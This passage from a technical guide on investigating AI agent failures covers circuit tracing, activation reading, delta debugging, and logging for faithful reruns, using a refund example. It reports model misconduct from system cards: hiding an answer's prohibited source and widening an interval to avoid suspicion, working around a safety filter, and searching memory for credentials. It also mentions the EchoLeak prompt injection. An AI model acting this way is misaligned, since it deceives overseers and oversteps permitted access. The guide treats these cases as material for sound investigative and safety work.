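Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most of its methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of reruns on edited transcripts, because inserted text and simulated tool results can make the model behave unusually. But it also says it is most confident in results that compare conditions, because an error in the automated judge tends to affect every condition alike. These statements are compatible if investigators use the model's reasoning to form explanations,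 then compare edited runs to choose among them.

### When a different prompt uses a different circuit

An investigator who has the model's weights can also read its *activations*, the internal values it computes at each token, or patch them, as Leong and colleagues did to study refusals. Another option is to draw an *attribution graph*, which traces how internal components contributed to one output. A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that appears to carry out a task.

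All of these results describe the model on the prompts the researchers used. If the engineer traces a refund in the stripped rerun, no path in the graph can begin at the 500-dollar figure, because that figure isn't in the input. The circuit can change even when the task stays the same.

Much of the evidence comes from *indirect object identification*, a task in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task is well known. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on two altered versions of the prompt that it should not have been able to solve, according to the original account of how it worked. The circuit solved them anyway, and most of its attention heads behaved almost as they had before.

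That result is often encouraging for an investigator because it suggests that a circuit can persist when the prompt changes. But the full model did worse on the altered prompts, while the isolated circuit did not. A circuit that persists may therefore no longer explain the whole model's behavior, because other components now affect the output too.

Later studies found much larger changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, matches a verb to its subject, and traced a separate circuit for each of many sentences built from different templates. Circuits for sentences with the same template overlapped substantially, but circuits for different templates had almost no overlap. The same pattern appeared in a second small model and on two other tasks, including the Mary-and-John task. The paper suggests that nobody may ever find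 one complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also traces one circuit per prompt and keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly. On the Mary-and-John task, the circuits clustered by prompt format, so the model reached the right answer in noticeably different ways.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found more stability in larger models. It studied how Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B rate text, for example on how grammatical a sentence is. It measured the overlap between two circuits, with sets of connections $A$ and $B$, as the share of all their connections that they have in common:

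$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

When the researchers reworded the instruction but kept the labels in the prompt, the overlap with the original circuit was 74.9 per cent for Qwen on one of the three tasks. Two circuits traced from separate halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 70 per cent, and random circuits by less than 5 per cent. Rewording the instruction therefore changed the circuit no more than using different examples did. Changing the labels as well had a greater effect, with overlaps between 38.8 and 55.7 per cent in one set of results.

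The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. *Demystifying Variance* compared circuits for individual sentences, while the rating study compared circuits drawn from sets of examples, which could average out some of the differences. An incident is a single prompt, so the findings on individual sentences are probably more relevant, although they come from much smaller models than those in today's agents.

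#### Circuits that vary with the method

Some of the variation comes from the methods for finding circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran one method repeatedly with the same settings, changing only the order in which it examined the attention heads within each layer. The circuits varied substantially. A second method has no random step, but just changing the names in the Mary-and-John sentences gave a different circuit.

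According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), better measurement would not remove the problem. These methods score how much each connection matters on each input, average the scores over a limited set of examples, and keep the connections above a cut-off. The scores vary between inputs even when calculated exactly, and small differences can change which connections pass the cut-off, producing different diagrams. The exact calculation took so much computation that the study ran it only on GPT-2 small and two tasks. The study also treated every connection as equally important, so it may have missed a stable core surrounded by less stable parts.

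There are signs of such stability in *CircuitSteer* (2026), which uses circuits to reduce toxic and sycophantic replies from the small model Gemma-2-2B. Circuits from two random draws of training examples overlapped by 77 per cent on average for toxicity and 58 per cent for sycophancy. *CircuitSteer* then averages over each circuit's components to get one direction in the model's activations. The directions from the two draws were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction), and they changed the model's replies by similar amounts. The averaged direction was more stable than the list of connections, at least over two draws.

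An engineer who turns off reasoning to make a rerun cheaper may change which internal process leads to the refund. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines circuit stability as a model's consistent use of one circuit across the parts of a task, and reports that prompting a model to reason step by step can produce it.

Before comparing circuits in the rebuilt run and the stripped rerun, an engineer needs to know how much they vary when nothing important has changed. Following the rating study's design, the engineer can trace the rebuilt run several times with harmless variations and treat the overlap among those circuits as the most overlap to expect from the stripped rerun. If the stripped rerun's circuit overlaps much less than that, the rerun is doing something different internally.

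Even then, the comparison can't show whether the input cause is the same. The two circuits might differ only because the prompts are laid out differently. They might also look alike only because both runs end in the same tool call, so both circuits would include the components that write it. Correcting the policy page tests the cause more directly, and it works even when the engineer has no access to the model's weights.

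### Reading activations on the original transcript

Researchers can avoid the changed-prompt problem by reading activations on the incident's own transcript. Anthropic did this for several sessions in which early versions of Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved, and described the work in the model's April 2026 system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. It used *sparse autoencoder features*, which are patterns in the activations that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, such as security risks. It also used an *activation verbaliser*, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

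In one session, the instructions prohibited the model from reading certain database records that contained the answer to its task. The model's search was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted it without disclosing its source and widened the confidence interval around it to avoid looking suspicious.

The cover-up was already plain from the model's written reasoning, where it wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". It was harder to judge whether the model had searched in order to find the answer, because the log would show the same query either way. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the query, and features for cheating only after the answer appeared, so it concluded that the model had probably found the answer by accident. This is useful evidence about intent that a rerun would not easily provide, but it depends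 on not finding worrying features, and the feature set could have missed some.

In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, so the model left a gap where the user could add it. While it wrote this workaround, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. The verbaliser, however, described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model registered that it was getting round a check but not that this was wrong. An investigator with only the features would probably have reported a more sinister explanation.

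#### One behaviour, stopped in two ways

Anthropic also reran a third session, in which the model had lacked the credentials it needed to sign a piece of code and had searched another program's memory for them. Both strengthening and weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code made the search rarer. When the feature was weaker, the model never considered searching the memory and did the task by ordinary means. When it was stronger, the model often called the task unsafe and refused.

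Counting only the searches would have made the two repairs look equally good. Tests that change the input can mislead in the same way, so it helps to record what the agent does in the runs that don't fail. In the refund case, the agent in the stripped rerun with the system prompt asks a colleague a question because it can't find a limit. In the rebuilt run with the corrected page, it refuses because 480 dollars is over the limit. Neither run issues a refund, but the different endings are further evidence that the original failures had different causes.

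#### What the readings added for Mythos 5

Anthropic applied similar tools to the PyPI transcript. The written reasoning for 234 of the model's actions explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the verbaliser, by then called a natural language autoencoder, indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that they were simulated. Another tool measured how closely the activations resembled those that usually come before particular words. It found traces of words like "probably" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that described a simulation and at 8.2 per cent in comparable text.

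Both results suggest that the model was less certain than it wrote, but the effects are small. Anthropic considers them inconclusive by themselves and gives them some weight because they agree with its other tests. It also notes that verbaliser output such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe a passage in which the model argues for continuing.

A reading of a model's activations is more useful when it leads to evidence that others can check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic says that natural language autoencoders helped its researchers find the training data responsible. Once researchers have the data, the explanation no longer depends on whether the tool described the activations correctly.

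#### Length, access and disagreement

Transcripts from real incidents are much longer than the prompts in circuit studies. The PyPI session contains about 1,880 actions and two compactions. Anthropic paused the model at different points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers in which the model acknowledged that they might peaked at about 88 per cent soon after it committed to the upload, fell to almost zero after the first compaction, and rose to about 40 per cent after the second. A finding at one step may therefore not hold a few hundred steps later, and nobody has traced circuits through a whole session that long.

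Access is a harder limit, because only someone who can run the weights can get the activations. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the transcripts and, according to Redwood Research, unusually high rate limits for analysing them, but transcripts record only what a model wrote, not what it computed. Nearly all the readings of models' internals from real incidents so far come from the companies that built the models, and outsiders can't repeat them.

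The tools can also give conflicting results. To detect whether Mythos Preview suspected a test without mentioning it, Anthropic used both the activation verbaliser and a *probe*, a simple measurement along one direction in the activations. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both tools flagged, which is sensible but leaves out cases that only one caught.

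An outside investigator who can query the model and edit its input may lose less than this suggests, since tools for reading activations did not help the agent tested by Karvonen and colleagues predict the effects of prompt edits.

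## Reducing the case without changing its cause

The engineer traced the refund to the outdated page and the lost message by rerunning the whole rebuilt context. If that context is 100,000 tokens long, each set of 50 reruns sends the model 5 million tokens, and an investigation needs many sets. With a 5,000-token version, each set would send only 250,000 tokens. *Reduction* means removing parts of a failing case to find a smaller one that still fails.

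A small case has advantages besides lower cost. The full context contains the customer's messages, which the shop may not be allowed to send to the model's provider or an outside researcher. Some methods, such as circuit tracing, are so far practical only on short prompts. Even simple statistical methods can require short inputs. In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (2013), Chen, Groce and colleagues sorted thousands of randomly generated programs that broke a JavaScript engine, so that programs triggering different bugs came first. Sorting barely helped when the programs were over 100 kilobytes, but once the researchers cut them to an average of 68 bytes, a developer could find the bugs 4.6 times faster with the sorted list than with a random order.

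### Delta debugging, step by step

The standard method of reduction is *delta debugging*, which Zeller and Hildebrandt developed for ordinary programs in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002). It needs an input that triggers the failure, a way to divide that input into parts, and an automatic test. The test reports whether the failure occurred, or that the result is unresolved, for example because the shortened input is no longer valid.

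1. Split the input into two halves and test each. If one half fails alone, keep it and start again.
2. If neither does, split the input into smaller parts. Test each part alone, then test what is left when each part is removed.
3. If a remainder still fails, keep it and go on removing parts of the same size. If nothing fails, make the parts smaller again.
4. Stop when the parts are single elements and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

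Zeller and Hildebrandt call the result *1-minimal*. Removing two elements together might still leave a smaller failing case, but checking every combination would take far too long.

In their worked example, the input has eight parts and the failure needs parts 1, 7 and 8. No half or quarter of the input triggers the failure by itself. The algorithm then drops parts 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, then 2, and finishes after 19 different tests. An input of $n$ elements takes at most $n^2 + 3n$ tests, and about $2\log_2 n$ in the best case. For 1,024 elements, that is about a million tests at worst and 20 at best.

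Reducing a real case usually takes far fewer runs than the worst case. When the Mozilla browser crashed while printing a web page, Zeller and Hildebrandt cut 95 recorded user actions to three in 82 runs, and 896 lines of the page to one line in 57 runs.

An AI agent's case can be reduced by removing messages, tool results or lines of the system prompt. *DDOR* (2026) applies delta debugging to wrongly refused prompts to isolate the shortest text that triggers the refusal. *VERSE* (2026) reduces whole agent sessions. The median failed session reproduced the same failing software tests with 8 of its 129 recorded steps, although about a fifth of the 298 sessions could not be shortened. A supervisor proposes which steps to keep, and in most cases its first proposal worked, which takes much less computation than blindly trying halves and quarters. The method appears to replay the recorded steps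 without asking the model for new ones. If so, it shows which actions broke the code, but not what led the model to take them.

Some cuts leave a case that isn't worth testing. MacIver (2019) gives the example of a check that compiles a C program at several optimisation levels and reports a bug if the outputs differ. A reducer can turn the program into one whose behaviour C leaves undefined. The outputs may then differ without any compiler bug, and the check will wrongly report one.

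Cutting steps from an agent's history can cause similar problems. If the engineer removes the step in which the agent wrote a file but leaves the file on disk, the history no longer explains why the file exists. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out the same problem with repairing an error in the history while the environment still shows the damage. The engineer should therefore remove a step together with its effects, and a tool call together with its result.

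### Judging each cut by a rate

Delta debugging assumes that one run settles whether a shortened case still fails. The rebuilt refund case fails in 24 per cent of runs, so a single run would reject a perfectly good cut about three times in four. The engineer has to run each candidate several times and accept the cut only if at least $k$ of $n$ runs fail. For a candidate with failure rate $p$, the chance of acceptance is

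$$P(\text{accept}) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Suppose the rate stays at 24 per cent when a cut keeps the cause and falls to 2 per cent when a cut removes it, as it did when the policy page was corrected. The table gives the chances for 20 runs per candidate. The last column assumes the search tries 16 candidates that lack the cause, as in the eight-part example.

| Failures needed in 20 runs | Accepts a good cut (per cent) | Accepts a bad cut (per cent) | Accepts at least one of 16 bad cuts (per cent) |
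|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 33.2 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 97.0 | 6.0 | 63 |
| 3 | 89.1 | 0.7 | 11 |

Accepting a cut when its reruns reproduce the failure only once, as most people would, almost guarantees that the search will remove the cause at some point. Requiring three failures is better. It rejects more good cuts, but that only leaves the case longer than necessary. Testing all 19 candidates would take 380 runs, 20 for each.

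Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, faced the same need for repeated runs with two systems that fail intermittently, a program that assigns lifts to passengers using a randomised search and a mobile robot in a simulator whose timing varies. Their basic method runs every candidate repeatedly, groups the failures by kind and compares them statistically with the original ones. Their faster versions test candidates speculatively, save intermediate results, and repeat the full statistical check only when necessary. The refund engineer could likewise try each cut five times and use 50 runs only for the promising ones.

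Valle and colleagues also found that the reduced inputs often failed more reliably than the originals. They attribute this to removing parts of the run that added random variation but were unrelated to the failure. The same could happen with an AI agent, but its failure rate could also rise because the reduction removed something that was restraining the model.

### When the smaller case has a different bug

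Software testers call it *slippage* when a reduced case triggers a different bug from the original. Zeller and Hildebrandt had already run into it in 2002, when they fed random characters to Unix programs and a 1,000-character input crashed the text formatter NROFF. Delta debugging cut the input to two characters, which also crashed NROFF, but at a different place in the program. When they counted only crashes with the same sequence of function calls as the original, the reduced input had 60 characters and took 3,547 test runs to find instead of 55. They note that a stricter definition of the failure always gives a larger case, because only the complete input produces the complete original behaviour.

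Their other example is a program that fails whenever a web page opens a tag without closing it. Given a page that opens and closes tag A and then opens tag B, delta debugging may return only the opening of tag A. That input fails, but in the original page the closing tag had corrected A, and the failure came from B. An agent's history contains many such corrections. If a user corrected a mistake three messages later and the reduction cuts the correction, the shortened case will fail because of a mistake that did no harm in deployment.

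Chen, Groce and colleagues measured how often slippage happens. For many of the compiler bugs, they had a patch that fixed only that bug, so they could check which bug each program triggered before and after reduction. Of 2,501 programs that crashed the C compiler GCC, one slipped from one bug to another. Of 1,298 that made GCC silently produce wrong code, 15 slipped. In the JavaScript engine SpiderMonkey, 23 per cent of the programs slipped.

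They suggest that the difference depends on how buggy the software was. A reduction produces a series of smaller and smaller failing programs, and if the software being tested has many faults, one of these programs is more likely to trigger another bug, which then "hijacks" the reduction. They add that slippage is easy to avoid when a bug has an unmistakable symptom, such as an error message with a line number, and harder when the bug is silent.

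A wrongful refund is closer to the silent kind, because the tool call doesn't show why the agent paid, and several causes could lead to the same payment. Nobody appears to have measured slippage for language-model agents, but SpiderMonkey's 23 per cent is probably a better guide than GCC's one in 2,501.

One remedy is to reduce the same case more than once. Holmes, Groce and Alipour tested two ways of doing this in *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*. The first, blocking, removes from the original input some of the elements that survived the first reduction and, if the input still fails, reduces it again, which forces a different result. The second runs the reduction ten times, trying the cuts in a random order each time. On small programs with two planted bugs, about 8 per cent of reductions slipped. When reduction had lost a bug, blocking recovered it in 56 per cent of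 cases and random ordering in 33 per cent. Blocking took about seven times as long as a single reduction, and random ordering about ten times as long.

The remedies did worse on real software. Only 3 of 113 SpiderMonkey reductions slipped, and blocking recovered none of them while random ordering recovered one. Holmes and colleagues attribute the lower slippage rate, about 3 per cent against the earlier 23 per cent, to their less aggressive reducer. That difference may matter more to an investigator than either remedy, since it suggests that stopping the reduction early itself protects against slippage.

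*VERSE* uses a strict definition of the failure instead. In one example, a 103-step session failed 14 software tests. The method rejected two shorter versions, one of them 12 steps long, because they failed only 5 of those tests. It accepted a different 12-step version that failed all 14. An engineer can define the refund failure just as strictly by requiring the same amount, the same earlier search and a mention of the 500-dollar limit in the model's reasoning. The last condition is the weakest, because a model's written reasoning is unreliable.

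An investigator who mainly wants to find the cause may not need a short case. Zeller and Hildebrandt's second algorithm starts from one input that fails and one that doesn't, and narrows the difference between them from both ends. For a program that crashed GCC, this took 59 tests and ended in a difference of two characters, while cutting the program to its minimum took 731 tests. The engineer could start with the recorded context and a copy with the policy page corrected and the lost message restored, and swap pieces between them. Both contexts stay close to full length, so the engineer is less likely to remove a restraint by accident.

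### The token-selection fault at Anthropic

A reduced case can be accurate and still lead to a bad fix. Anthropic described an example in its September 2025 postmortem, which also covered misrouted requests and corrupted output.

Top-p sampling, which Anthropic typically sets to 0.99 or 0.999, requires sorting the possible next tokens by probability. On Google's TPUs, a Claude model is spread across many chips, so the sorting requires coordination between them. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The company deployed a workaround.

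In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers merged a change that included a minimised reproducer, a short piece of code that showed the fault by itself. They traced the fault to mismatched precision. Claude's models compute next-token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's vector processor natively uses 32 bits, so the compiler, XLA, converts some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore run at different precisions and disagree, and the token was sometimes dropped from consideration. The compiler's default settings allow this conversion, so Anthropic had worked around expected behaviour rather than a compiler bug.

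On 26 August (25 August in the postmortem's summary of the fault), Anthropic deployed rewritten sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The new code left out the December workaround because, Anthropic writes, "we believed we'd solved the root cause".

The workaround had also been masking a deeper error in *approximate top-k*, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. It was meant to risk mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The error also changed depending on which operations ran before or after top-k and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

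Anthropic confirmed the error on Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the error. It could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, which is slightly less efficient, and sent the compiler's engineers another reproducer, which gives correct results on ordinary processors.

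Anthropic reports that the small case explained the mismatch and that its engineers took that explanation for the root cause. Removing the workaround then exposed a second error that the workaround had hidden. Anthropic does not say that the first reproducer was wrong, or blame reduction for the mistake. It also doesn't say whether approximate top-k had caused any of the dropped tokens in December 2024.

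The top-k error depends on the batch size and the surrounding operations. A short program has different ones from the full system, so a reproducer for the mismatch would probably not have shown that error. The second reproducer shows that reduction could isolate the top-k error too, once the engineers knew where to look. Zeller and Hildebrandt expected failures to have several causes. Their reduced Mozilla page kept only one of several tags that could crash the browser, and they recommend fixing the first cause, repeating the original test and reducing again if it still fails. For Anthropic, the original test would have been to run the full sampling software without the workaround, at many batch sizes and on each model.

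The refund shop could make a similar mistake. Suppose it has staff approve every refund above 100 dollars after the incident, then uses a short case to find the outdated page, repairs the search tool and drops the approvals. The harness can still lose the next rule given in a conversation, and staff would no longer be there to catch the resulting errors.

### Cutting down the refund case

The most reliable way to guard against slippage is to repeat the matched-change test after every large cut. The test changes the suspected cause in both versions and compares the effects. In each successive row of the table, the engineer removes more of the refund case, then runs that version 50 times with the recorded page and 50 times with the corrected one. The numbers are again invented.

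| Version | Refunds, page says 500 dollars | Refunds, page says 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Full rebuilt run | 12 | 1 |
| Order history and product details removed | 13 | 1 |
| Conversation summary also removed | 18 | 2 |
| System prompt also removed | 21 | 17 |

The first column shows that the failure still occurs after every cut, most often in the smallest case. But without the system prompt, the agent pays in 17 of 50 runs even when the corrected page sets the limit at 100 dollars. That cut has changed the cause of the failure, so the engineer should put the system prompt back. The cut before it looks safe, because the rise from 12 refunds to 18 could be chance and correcting the page still prevents nearly all of them.

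That third version is good enough for studying how the model uses the policy page, but it can't be used to test a repair to the harness because it no longer contains the summary that lost the limit. The engineer therefore has to keep the full case and try every repair on it before closing the investigation. Similarly, *SEDCoT* (2026), a system that uses a language model to translate old COBOL programs, first attempts repairs with the full failing input. It uses delta debugging only in the last round, because delta debugging with a test that checks only for failure can shrink an input to one that crashes for another reason.

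Deleting text also moves everything before it closer to the model's decision, which can change how strongly an instruction affects the model. Replacing the text with neutral filler of the same length avoids this, although it saves no tokens. If the engineer wants the shorter version, comparing it once with the filler version shows whether the length mattered.

Anonymising a case also changes it. In Anthropic's reruns, the model never backed off when its target had a fictitious name. An engineer who replaces the customer's name and order number before sharing the case should rerun both columns with the replacements.

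The report should list, in order, what the engineer removed or replaced to produce the small case, with the counts for both columns before and after each change. Otherwise a reader who sees no system prompt in the small case may assume the original incident had none either.

### What a partial rerun allows a report to claim

Investigators often can't restore everything, and they should word their claims accordingly. The strongest kind of claim is that an agent failed because of something in its history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that investigators who make this claim should restore the agent's state partway through the run, change only the part of the history they blame, and let the agent continue, or use a method validated against such tests. Reading the transcript doesn't meet this standard, because a reader can't tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure.

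They also want investigators to measure how well the restored state matches the original, and one of their experiments shows why. They saved snapshots of 24 states in an agent benchmark with tools that fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. In all 24 states, five copies restored from the same snapshot with the same seed matched one another. But the copies differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time, because the snapshots had not recorded the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the snapshots included that position, every copy matched the live run.

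Reruns can agree with one another and still all differ from the deployed run, so investigators should compare them with the deployed run's log. In the experiment, the final scores were the same in every condition, so comparing outcomes would have missed the differences. No model took part, so the experiment doesn't show that such differences change what a model does.

The table suggests wording for the refund case, depending on what the engineer managed to do.

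| What the engineer did | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Restored every part from records and checked the rebuilt run against the log | "The agent failed under the recorded conditions in 12 of 50 reruns." |
| Also changed the suspected cause | "Correcting the policy page cut refunds from 12 in 50 to 1 in 50. The outdated page caused most of them." |
| Had to regenerate a missing part | "The agent failed under reconstructed conditions, with a newly written summary." |
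| Used a different model | "A related model failed in the same context. The original model was not available." |
| Shortened the case and repeated the matched-change test | "A shortened case fails and responds to the same correction. It omits the parts listed below." |
| Left parts out without testing their effect | "A similar failure is possible." |
| Saw no failure in 20 complete reruns | "The failure did not recur in 20 reruns, which still allows a rate of up to 14 per cent." |

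Even the second row describes only the reruns, but the shop will want to know about one customer's refund. If the measured rates were exact (24 per cent with the old page and 2 per cent with the new one), at least 22 of every 24 such refunds would not have happened with the correct page. With only 50 runs behind each rate, "the outdated page probably caused this refund" is about the strongest claim the report should make.

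Anthropic similarly stated some claims about the token-selection fault with more certainty than others. It described the error as confirmed for Haiku 3.5, but wrote only that it "could have impacted" some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

The stripped rerun with the customer's message and the refund tool belongs in the sixth row. The model paid in 15 of 50 runs, so the report can state that it may pay 480 dollars when nothing in its context sets a limit. The rerun provides no evidence about whether that ever happens in the shop's own system.

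## Keeping records that allow a faithful rerun

To report that the outdated page caused most of the refunds, the engineer needed the request that the harness sent to the model, the summary in that request, and the page that the search tool returned. The shop has to save all of these during the session, because the harness may discard its summary when the conversation ends, someone corrects the policy page, and the provider can replace the model.

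An ordinary business log would show only that the agent refunded 480 dollars at a certain time. tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics*, a blog post about a similar invented refund, says such a log holds "the conclusion and not the premise". That description also fits the customer message that the engineer first copied out and reran. The post gives no data on how many teams keep logs like this.

### What to record at each model call

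The table lists what the shop's harness should save every time it calls the model. The right-hand column gives a wrong explanation an investigator could easily reach without that record, then what really happened.

| Record | Wrong explanation without it |
|---|---|
| Exact context sent to the model | "The agent ignored the 100-dollar limit." The summary had dropped the limit, though the visible transcript still includes it. |
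| Model snapshot and server build | "It was a fluke, since it no longer happens." The provider has replaced the weights or repaired the server. |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | "The agent never pays." The engineer reran the case at temperature 0, and the shop runs its agent at 1. |
| Harness version and feature flags | "The customer must be mistaken." Staff use a build in which the bug does not appear. |
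| Tool results as returned, including errors | "The model made up the 500-dollar limit." The search tool returned it on an outdated page. |
| The model's reasoning | "The agent gave in to a pushy customer." Its reasoning cites the page and never mentions the customer's tone. |
| Time of each call and each tool result | "The agent misread the policy page." The shop corrected the page an hour after the agent read it. |
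| Probabilities of the tokens the model wrote | "The rebuilt run is faithful, since it also ends in a refund." The rebuilt run gives the recorded text a far lower probability. |

The harness should save the context when it sends the request, after compacting the history, pruning old tool results and inserting any memories.

A version name doesn't reliably identify the text a model received. In an example from tianpan.co, a colleague fixes a typo in a prompt called "prompt-v3.1" and republishes it under the same name, so older log entries now point to text that the model never received. The post recommends storing each prompt once under its *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. It also recommends this for sampling settings, which few teams track as carefully as their prompts.

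If the harness shortens tool results, the log needs both the full result and the shortened one. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its harness did not show it all the error messages in the terminal. A log with only the full output would make the agent appear to have ignored errors it never saw, while a log with only the shortened output would hide that the tool had reported them.

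Recorded times help most when the investigator can compare them with a dated list of changes. Anthropic admits that when complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August 2025, it did not immediately connect them with the routine load-balancing change it had made that day, and that it had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. Ezell and colleagues recommend a change log for every new model version, covering its training and the code around it. The shop needs its own log of changes to prompts, tools and policy pages.

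Only the provider can see the server build, but a customer can save each response's identifier and any system fingerprint so that the provider can later look up which servers handled the request. Token probabilities are the easiest item to do without. Many reasoning models don't return them, and a provider that still has the weights and the exact context can compute them later. They are worth saving mainly if the provider may soon retire the model.

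### How far existing recommendations go

Ezell and colleagues separate the information that belongs in an incident report from the information companies should keep for investigators who ask. The report should give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings such as temperature and random seed, the tools involved, and a redacted version of the logs. Companies should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters and the code that interprets the model's output.

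They also want companies to record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, for example the contents of a shopping cart. This is a useful addition to the table above, because if the agent makes a new query during a rerun, investigators need to know what the database held.

Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might help in the first case but would do little in the second. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate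 prompts and the model's reasoning.

The closest thing to a common format for logs of model calls is *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. A *span* is OpenTelemetry's record of one operation, such as one call to a model. These conventions still had the status "Development" in April 2026. According to its *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project has since moved them to a separate repository, so some details may have changed.

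The conventions assign each field a requirement level. Only the operation type and provider name are always required. The requested model's name is required if it is available, and the seed is required if the request includes one. Most sampling settings are "recommended". The text of the conversation is "opt-in", so the logging software leaves it out unless someone turns it on.

| Record | Ezell and colleagues | OpenTelemetry, general table for model calls |
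|---|---|---|
| Exact context | Keep in full, report a redacted version | Opt-in, and the software may shorten it |
| Model snapshot | Report the exact version | Name requested and name returned |
| Server build | Recreate the same runtime environment for serious cases | No field |
| Sampling settings | Report temperature and seed | Recommended, seed if the request has one |
| Reasoning effort | Not listed by name | No field |
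| Harness version and flags | Keep a log of code changes | No field |
| Tool results | Keep, with errors and the tool's state | Opt-in, as part of the next call's input |
| Reasoning | Keep | Opt-in, if the saved output includes it |
| Times | Keep | Start and end of each span |
| Token probabilities | Not listed | No field |

Some providers have extra conventions. For example, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* extends the general table, so a log of calls to OpenAI may contain fields that the table lacks.

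For a rerun, the opt-in default matters more than the missing fields. If the shop installed standard logging software and kept the default settings, its log of the refund would contain a model name, a temperature and some token counts, but not the summary or the outdated page. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out messages by default because they are likely to contain personal data, and tool definitions because they can be very long.

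The default fields still help catch some mistakes. The returned model name can show which snapshot an alias pointed to, and the counts of total and cached input tokens can reveal a rebuilt context that is too short or a harness that altered the history.

### What full records cost

Saving every request in full takes a lot of space because each request repeats most of the one before it. Suppose a session has 200 model calls, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the context. The context ends at 200,000 tokens and averages about 100,000. For $N$ calls that each add $a$ tokens, the amounts to store are

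$$S_{\text{full}} = a\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2}, \qquad S_{\text{additions}} = aN.$$

The full requests come to about 20 million tokens and the additions to 200,000, or about 80 MB and 0.8 MB at roughly 4 bytes per token of English text. Doubling the number of calls in a session quadruples the space needed for full requests but only doubles it for additions. A thousand 200-call sessions a month would take 80 GB as full requests or 0.8 GB as additions.

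tianpan.co warns against saving only what changed since the previous turn, because such a log cannot reproduce a context that the harness has trimmed or summarised. That is a fair objection to a log of additions alone. The harness can meet it by also logging removals and by saving a hash of each request:

1. At each call, the harness saves the new text that entered the context. If it removed or replaced anything, it saves a note of which items it took out and what it put in their place.
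2. It computes a hash of the exact request it is about to send and saves that too.
3. After an incident, the engineer applies the saved additions and removals in order, up to the call under investigation, and computes the hash of the result.
4. If the two hashes match, the engineer has the original request. If they don't, the engineer checks earlier calls to find the first mismatch, which is where the log became incomplete.

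A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 200 of them add 6.4 KB to the session. The harness has to compute each hash from the exact bytes it sends, because even reordering the fields changes the hash. A mismatch therefore doesn't show whether the difference mattered. If the model's token probabilities are available, the engineer can judge that by checking how likely the recorded output is in the rebuilt context.

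Suppose the shop in the refund case had saved the customer's messages and the hashes, but not the summary. The reassembled request would match its hash at every call before the compaction and fail to match at the first call after it. The engineer would then know that the harness had changed the history at that point, and would not trust a rerun with the full transcript. However, the engineer could not recover the missing summary from the hash.

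For calls that move money or delete data, the shop can also save the whole request. A context of 100,000 tokens takes about 400 KB, so 1,000 refunds a month would need only 400 MB.

Some teams save money by logging only a sample of sessions, but this works badly for rare failures. If the shop logs one session in 100 and the agent fails in one session in 1,000, the shop will capture a failing session about once in 100,000 sessions, or once every eight years or more on average at 1,000 sessions a month. tianpan.co suggests logging everything and moving it to cheaper storage as it ages, with the last few days on fast disks and anything older than about three months in slow storage at roughly a hundredth of the price. It also recommends indexing logs by customer and transaction, since an investigator usually starts with a complaint about one refund.

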